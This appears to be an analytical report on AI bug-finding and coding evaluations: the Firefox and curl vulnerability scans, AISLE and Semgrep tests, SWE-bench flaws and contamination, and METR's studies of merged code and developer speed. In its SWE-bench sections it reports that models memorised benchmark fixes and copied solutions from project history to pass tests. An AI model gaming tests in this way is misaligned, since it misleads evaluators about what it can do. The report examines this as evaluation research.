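Mozilla started small, using Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox. Engineers watched the agent work and adjusted the prompts, then ran many copies in parallel, each on its own file. They also had to build systems to remove duplicates, track bugs and get the fixes into a release. Mozilla says this took a lot of trial and error, and that the result is specific to Firefox. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, including the fixes.

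Once the pipeline worked, switching models was trivial. Mozilla found that, with a better model, the pipeline identified more potential bugs, wrote better test cases and explained the problems more clearly.

### What changed between the two searches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, says the 271 is "over ten times more" than Opus 4.6 had found. The arithmetic is right, but more than the model changed between the two searches. Anthropic ran the January search with its own harness, while Mozilla ran the later one with a pipeline its engineers had tuned for weeks. The second search may also have been much larger, since Mozilla published neither the number of runs nor the cost. Mozilla credits two main factors, more capable models and much better techniques for using them.

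Its breakdown of all 423 security fixes released in April gives some idea of the model's share.

| Source of the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | About 37 |
| Random-input testing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

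Within one pipeline, Mythos Preview led to about eight times as many fixes as all the other models together. This comparison is better than 271 against 22 because the harness is the same. But Mozilla probably gave most of the work to the newest model, so the difference partly reflects how much Mozilla used each model.

The count of 271 may also understate the model's ability. The earlier searches had already removed some flaws, and Mozilla used an "early version" of Mythos Preview, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

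Anthropic's crash test allows a rough guess at how much of the twelvefold rise came from the model. If Mythos Preview is two to four times as productive as Opus 4.6 under equal conditions, the harness, the budget and everything else account for the remaining factor of three to six. This is only an illustration, because the crash test used different software. Mozilla could measure the real figure by running both models on the same old version of Firefox with the same budget.

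### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone who had access ran a scan instead and sent him the report on 6 May. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team had expected a long list, but the report contained five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

After several hours of work, the team confirmed one of the five reported vulnerabilities and rated it low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts four false positives, but Stenberg counted three.) The scan also found other ordinary bugs, for a total of about twenty problems. Stenberg found these well explained, with almost no false alarms.

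Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He thought it might be slightly better than earlier tools, but saw no sign of a large difference. He also noted that the earlier tools had more easy bugs to find, which is the best reason to be careful with his conclusion. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

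### Forty-five reports in November

In late October, curl signed up for OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November the project received 45 vulnerability reports at once, one rated medium and 44 rated low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg published the team's verdicts on the 45 reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
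| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Anthropic does not seem to say which model the scanner uses, so these results can't confidently be credited to Mythos Preview. They also exclude the scanner's best find, a flaw in how curl uploads data, which an Anthropic employee had used the scanner to discover in September. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity, and Stenberg's team brought the next release forward by two weeks because of it.

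By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Handling the reports took so much work that the project stopped accepting them throughout July. Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in Anthropic's programme if its findings remained so trivial.

### Were the easy flaws already gone?

Earlier searches can strongly affect the count, as a hypothetical project with 100 flaws shows. Of these flaws, 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard. In each search, an old tool finds 90% of the remaining easy flaws and 10% of the remaining hard ones, while a new model finds 90% and 50%.

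| State of the code | Old tool finds | New model finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never searched | 74 | 82 |
| After one search with the old tool, and fixes | 9 | 16 |

The new model finds more flaws than the old tool when both search the same code. But if the old tool runs first, it finds 74 flaws and the new model finds 16, which makes the old tool look far better. The new model's lead is clearer on code that the old tool has already searched. Most of the easy flaws are gone, and the new model finds nearly twice as many of the rest as the old tool does. A team comparing two models should therefore run both on the same version of its code before fixing anything that either finds.

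This explanation fits curl fairly well. Several AI tools had examined its code over most of a year, whereas large-scale AI searches of Firefox had begun only in 2026. People and random-input tools had also tested Firefox heavily, but they find different flaws, such as those that need no reasoning about distant parts of the program. Maintainers can also remove flaws without finding them one by one. Mozilla's logs contain many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had once used, and all of them failed because Mozilla had since closed off the whole route. Size also matters, since curl has 176,000 lines of code and Firefox has many times more.

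But the earlier searches can't be the whole explanation, because curl still had many flaws left. It had published 188 vulnerabilities by the May scan. The total number of security fixes had reached 215 two releases later, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October. That makes nearly 50 in five months. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May, but curl is nearly 30 years old and most were probably already there, so the Mythos Preview scan must have missed dozens.

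Epoch AI inferred in June that earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That was a reasonable reading of a single low-rated flaw, but it looks much weaker now. In September, Anthropic's scanner found a high-rated memory error in curl's HTTP/2 code, which the May scan had listed as covered while reporting no memory errors anywhere.

The curl scan in May might have found more with a different harness or a larger budget. According to the scan's notes, its agents read the files in parallel and then checked each suspected flaw against the source code. Mozilla's and Anthropic's agents also ran the program to test their ideas. The curl scan was a single search by one person, while OpenBSD got about a thousand runs. Stenberg was judging what the scan found, which is what matters to a maintainer who receives it, but his judgment is weaker evidence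 of what the model could find.

### Bug or vulnerability

Of the 45 reports in November, 41 described a real problem. The scanner's precision can therefore fairly be given as 91%, counting every real bug, or 11%, counting only vulnerabilities.

The 11% partly reflects curl's decision to raise its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. The project did this because AI tools kept finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Flaws that the team would once have accepted as vulnerabilities were now classed as ordinary bugs. Even so, 80% of the scanner's reports were classed as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality, but thought the scanner classed bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

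Anthropic's own data on other projects show a milder version of this problem. By late May, outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

Unlike curl's maintainers, Mozilla rates a flaw by its symptoms and assumes an attacker could exploit it. That makes sense for a browser, which runs code from any website the user visits. The code that calls curl usually comes from a programmer who has no reason to attack it, so curl's maintainers can ask whether a flaw would ever hurt a real user. The same kind of memory error could therefore count as a high-severity vulnerability in Firefox and an ordinary bug in curl.

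The two projects also have different kinds of flaws. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. All 112 bugs that it found with Opus 4.6 and reported to Mozilla were real. In curl, only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Most of the others presumably cause no crash, so it is easier to dispute whether they are flaws. A security team whose code is mostly web applications will probably have an experience closer to curl's.

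### How much of the rise did money buy?

Epoch AI counted new high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Mythos Preview came out, and Epoch AI expected the figures to grow further because entries often appear well after discovery.

Spending rose at the same time, so the timing is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, enough for 5,000 searches at the price of the OpenBSD one. OpenAI had its own programme. Epoch AI argues that earlier models might have found many of these flaws if somebody had paid for as many runs.

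As in XBOW's tests, extra runs can make up for a weaker model. A model that finds a certain flaw in 3% of its runs has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs, while a model that finds it in 1% of runs needs 300 runs for the same chance. In a chart of flaws found per month, a threefold better model would look the same as a threefold larger budget.

CVE entries are also a poor unit for measuring this. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds internally, so the 271 from Mythos Preview were included in just three entries, which together covered 316 bugs. Some browser makers publish no entries for flaws they find themselves. A CVE count could therefore miss most of a large improvement at one company and fully record a small one at another.

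Reports from the partners do not separate the two causes either. Anthropic wrote that several of them were finding bugs more than ten times as fast, without giving their budgets before and after. (The partners also received free access, so Epoch AI did not treat them as neutral.)

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that older models had been too, and that its practical advantage was probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. The conclusion about finding vulnerabilities has held up fairly well, but the 62.4% figure in Anthropic's own update makes the one about practical advantage more doubtful.

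### AISLE's test with one function

AISLE, one of the companies whose tools had already searched curl, sells a system for finding and repairing flaws. Its founder, Fort, argued that much cheaper models could do a good part of what Anthropic had shown. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had described in detail and gave small models the function containing each one.

One was a 17-year-old flaw in the part of FreeBSD, another operating system, that shares files over a network. The flawed function copies data from a network message into a fixed space without checking that it fits. All eight models spotted this, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, because it depends on a number growing so large that the computer reads it as negative. One small model explained it completely and another partly. Qwen3 32B, which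 had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort's prompts gave the models a lot of help. They explained where the data came from, and some suggested issues to consider, such as integer wraparound. Fort acknowledged this and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully independent search.

More seriously, a reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when shown the repaired function. Fort tested six models on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and published the results. Of the 18 answers, 12 wrongly called the function vulnerable, and only one model was right every time. The other five often gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there, as GPT-4 had done with PrimeVul's pairs.

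Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, even for a model that makes few mistakes. If a program has 10,000 functions and 5 of them are vulnerable, a model that recognises all 5 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 500 false positives. The same model would get a perfect score on a test that includes only the 5 vulnerable functions, because the test doesn't measure false positives. Such a test also doesn't measure whether the model can decide what to look for without a hint, such as that numbers might wrap around.

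### Semgrep's test with whole files

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, the company behind the static analyser of that name, tested how much the narrowing mattered. It tested five models on the same two flaws, giving each model the whole file in one test and only the faulty function in another. Semgrep simply asked the models to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times.

The table counts the runs in which a model gave the right flaw as its main finding and explained a good part of how it works. The explanation had to cover at least two of the flaw's three components for OpenBSD, and part of the mechanism for FreeBSD.

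| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, also did much better with single functions. In one run, however, it described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

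Most models went from near-zero to near-perfect results when given one function instead of a whole file, and even a whole file is a tiny part of an operating system. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that search is the harder part.

Semgrep's data are more favourable to the models than its headline claim that none of them found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw works every time they were given only the affected function. The whole-file results also depend on the grading. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but Semgrep did not count it as the main finding because the model reported something else first. A maintainer who read the whole report would still have seen the function named.

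Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that fails all eight could still have a true success rate as high as 31% (at 95% confidence), and even a 1% rate would be enough in a search with a thousand runs. Semgrep used a single plain prompt, while Anthropic's agents could run the program and check their ideas. Neither Semgrep nor AISLE gave Mythos Preview the same test, so their results don't show how far ahead it was.

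### AISLE's reply and its record of finds

AISLE answers the objection about search by arguing that a good harness narrows the search itself. Anthropic's harness also splits a program into files and ranks them before any agent looks for flaws. To test the idea, AISLE built a deliberately simple scanner, which Fort described in *System Over Model* about a week after the first tests. For every file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on where outside data enters. The scanner then sends a second request to look for flaws using that briefing, and several rounds of sceptical review discard weak findings. The scanner can search the project's text but cannot run any code.

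On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs with this scanner. With Semgrep's plain prompt, it had reported the flaw as its main finding in only two of eight runs. The prompts and the briefing probably helped, though some of the difference may come from grading, and three runs are very few. The reviews seem to have helped too. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, had wrongly called the repaired function vulnerable in all three of its earlier runs. With the scanner, it no longer reported that flaw in the repaired code. It found the flaw in the old version in two of three runs, so a single run can easily miss it. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside user, clearbluejar, tried the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files, and both results at first looked like misses.

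AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with coding assistants and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same file-sharing code as the flaw Anthropic found, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Model use for all of this, including the tests and a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

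So small models can find new flaws without anyone pointing them to the right function. How well they do it is much less clear, because nobody checked most of the surviving findings. The best hint of how many flaws they miss is that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 that AISLE's commercial system had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort also expected the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws the company had found, which depend on a program's logic.

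AISLE's commercial system has a much stronger record. By April 2026, the company counted more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one OpenSSL release. Its total in curl later grew from 5 to 35, and Stenberg wrote that AISLE had found more vulnerabilities in curl than any other group or individual. This is good evidence that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws in well-tested software. It doesn't show that cheap models are enough, because the system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, and AISLE's engineers spent a lot of time on curl.

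Direct comparisons between Anthropic and AISLE rest on published counts. Of the eight security advisories FreeBSD issued in April 2026, three credited Anthropic and three credited AISLE, as Fort pointed out in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. But at the start of that month, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched, so its published total was bound to be low. Fort later cited a University of California, Berkeley tracker that showed AISLE ahead of Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of flaws with CVEs. AISLE had been searching live software since mid-2025, many months before Mythos Preview existed.

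## SWE-bench and METR's studies: passing tests, merged code and developers' time

At curl, 41 of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner described a real problem, but the maintainers accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities. Software engineering has better data on this kind of gap. The evaluator METR asked maintainers to judge AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Claude's score nearly doubled while ZeroPath's scanner gained little. In separate trials, METR timed developers working with and without AI.

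### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects whose developers have since fixed the bugs. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but it does not see the project's tests, which its repair must pass.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different but correct fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The tests require a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

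To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new test, compared with 16% of the original. The reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

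### Why OpenAI stopped using the test

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it asked other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had limited the gain. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

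They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, loads a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three together.

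The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole test. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had been confident was the share of faulty tasks. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a model scoring 80.9% would be close to the maximum.

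OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini produced the new line of code from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 got a hint that mentioned a missing username, and its reply included the original fix's additional check for a missing password.

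Contamination helps most on the faulty tasks, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which add 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-task test. That is about as much as scores rose in the previous six months. This doesn't prove that memorisation produced the gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

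OpenAI published selected examples of contamination but did not report how common it was, so its claim that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test is plausible but unmeasured. It also had a commercial reason to drop a test that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified itself, and anyone can compare the models' answers with the projects' public fixes.

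### SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months as the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a Scale AI test with longer tasks, 731 of them public. It retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in a separate review.

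If the 30% of tasks that are broken were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. The best models score higher than that, so they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solutions from the projects' version history.

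OpenAI did not name another replacement, but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, because bug reports and tests from real projects often don't match each other. Better-written tests would fix that problem, but a project's maintainers could still reject a patch that passed them.

### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR first compared tests with human judgement in August 2025. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task several times and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 57%.

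METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed. They judged that none could be merged, meaning added to the main version of a project's code, without substantial further work.

| Problem | Among the 4 that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
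| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the developers' tests was a good sign that the code worked, but patches that passed had nearly as many other problems as patches that failed. Only four patches passed, so the percentages are very rough. Both projects are large and strict about documentation and tests, and a team with looser standards might have accepted some of these patches.

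### What maintainers accepted

For the larger study of March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest as reviewers, instead of using its own staff. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or send back.) The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. To check whether the tests reject good work, METR also included a few patches that had failed, and found that the tests had rejected good work on only 1 of 27 tasks.

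The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 points below the test scores on average, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their solutions to about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

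The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. A gap remains across that whole range, though its size depends a good deal on the human baseline.

The comparison favoured the models in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and every passing patch in the 2025 study had lacked tests. But it also put them at a disadvantage, because each model had only one attempt, while the human patches had usually gone through several rounds of comments before the projects merged them.

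Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

### Did better test scores bring more accepted code?

For a team choosing between models, the size of the gap matters less than whether a model with a higher test score also gets more patches accepted. METR's estimates of time horizons give some indication of this. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

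| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed the tests twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its time horizon was not longer by the maintainers' standard. METR found that its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Opus 4 also passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did hardly any better by the maintainers' standard, because they rejected many of the additional working patches for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, so it passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 but had twice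 the time horizon by the maintainers' standard.

METR warns that these time horizons are unstable because most tasks on SWE-bench Verified are of similar length. Differences of two or three minutes could therefore be due to chance.

Over the whole period, the adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this is also weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release, and at scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The study shows fairly well that test scores overstated how much of a model's work maintainers would accept, but not whether the overstatement was growing. All five models are now old, and METR says newer ones might do differently.

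### How much work would it take to repair a rejected patch?

A rejected patch can still be useful if it is quick to fix. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a patch that had passed the tests ready to merge, a third of the 78 minutes that such a task took from scratch. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed, still half an hour less than starting from scratch.

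The real saving was probably much smaller. The estimates leave out the time spent writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading someone else's code. METR's staff could also see the finished human version, so they already knew what the patch should look like.

The 2026 study suggests that some rejected patches were nearly ready but most were not. Maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. If a rating of at least 80% counts as success, the unadjusted gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points. So roughly a third of the patches that passed the tests but failed the review were at least 80% finished, assuming that maintainers rated every accepted patch that highly.

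METR thinks that better prompts could resolve many of the problems. Its agents had a basic harness and no chance to respond to comments. Telling an agent that it forgot the documentation takes a few seconds, and examples of a project's style might prevent the mistake. Better prompts seem likely to help, especially with formatting and missing tests, but a reminder about style would not fix a patch that solves the wrong problem. Neither study measured how much of the gap better prompting would close.

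### The 2025 trial: slower, but convinced of being faster

Earlier in 2025, METR had timed developers at their normal work, which gives much better evidence than an estimate of repair time. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks they meant to do anyway. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

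The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Davison's article for IBM, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken about 48.

At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. METR later wrote that the difference between passing tests and passing review makes it slightly less surprising. The result applies to people who knew their projects very well and used tools from early 2025, and it is now out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable for the early months but much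 harder to believe a few months later, because the models had improved so much.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial had 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned readers not to trust them.

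| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial's estimates suggest a modest time saving, but both intervals include zero. The main problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

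Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take two hours with or without AI, and three take two hours with AI and ten without. AI cuts the total from 44 hours to 20, or by 55%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

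METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true saving. The missing people and tasks support this, but some of the other problems could have made the figures either too high or too low. A few developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and if it was worse with AI, some of the time saved was not a real saving. METR now thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks they least want to do without AI.

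### Felt speed since the trials

The first trial appears to be the only study that compared perceived and measured speed in the same people on the same measure. The evidence for the 40-point difference is therefore limited to 16 developers, but it is a good reason to be careful with impressions, including those Valentine collected from other founders. Later figures for perceived speed are much higher, but nobody has timed the people who gave them.

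Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent estimated that they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial that spring measured a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more realistic, but they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could easily be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them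 and concluded both were exaggerating.

In November 2026, METR reported on AI research at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The first figure concerns individuals' output and the second concerns the progress of the company's models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how wrong either one is. The productivity figure also comes partly from informal polls. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

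### From tests passed to time saved

A model can pass more tests without getting more of its changes accepted, as Opus 4 did. Whether accepted changes save time depends on how long people spend instructing the model and checking its work.

Suppose a bug takes a developer 60 minutes to fix by hand. Instructing an agent and reviewing its patch takes 20 minutes, and if the patch is unusable, the developer starts from scratch. The averages from METR's 2026 study can serve as estimates of the agent's success rate.

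| Assumption | Expected time per bug |
| --- | --- |
| Every patch that passes the tests is usable (58%) | 45 minutes |
| Only patches that a maintainer would accept are usable (33%) | 60 minutes |
| As above, but the developer repairs the other passing patches in 20 minutes each | 50 minutes |

A team that relied on the test score would expect to save a quarter of its time. It would save nothing if it discarded every patch that failed review, and about a sixth if it repaired the better ones. Review time matters just as much. If review took 35 minutes instead of 20, even repairing the better patches would take longer than working by hand. A new model that writes longer patches, which take longer to review, could therefore pass more tests and get more changes accepted but still slow the team down.

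When code changes take less effort, developers may also do work that they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far smaller than the eightfold increase in merged code.

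Large time savings on particular tasks similarly become smaller gains in total output. METR (2026) considers an estimate, based on people's conversations with Claude, that AI cuts the time for a task by 80%. That makes the task five times as fast, but if such tasks are only 11% of all work, total output rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to give Claude the parts of a job where it saves the most time.

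In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish between the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain in the value of their work, and the gain on the tasks they do now. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has a large gain on that task, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth a day's work. Consistent with this, respondents to METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

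## Epoch AI and OpenAI: tests drawn from their own work

METR's trials timed people on coding tasks, whereas Epoch AI and OpenAI assessed how well AI agents did parts of each organisation's own research work. They published their results a day apart in November 2026. Epoch AI gave six models a small set of its regular tasks, and its staff marked the results by hand. OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them in their ordinary work. Both found a lot of progress during 2026, but much more in some kinds of work than in others.

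### Epoch AI's eleven tasks

In February 2026, Epoch AI employee Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmarks all seem to face the same bottlenecks, and that having people judge AI on real tasks is an underrated alternative.

By October, the test had grown to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

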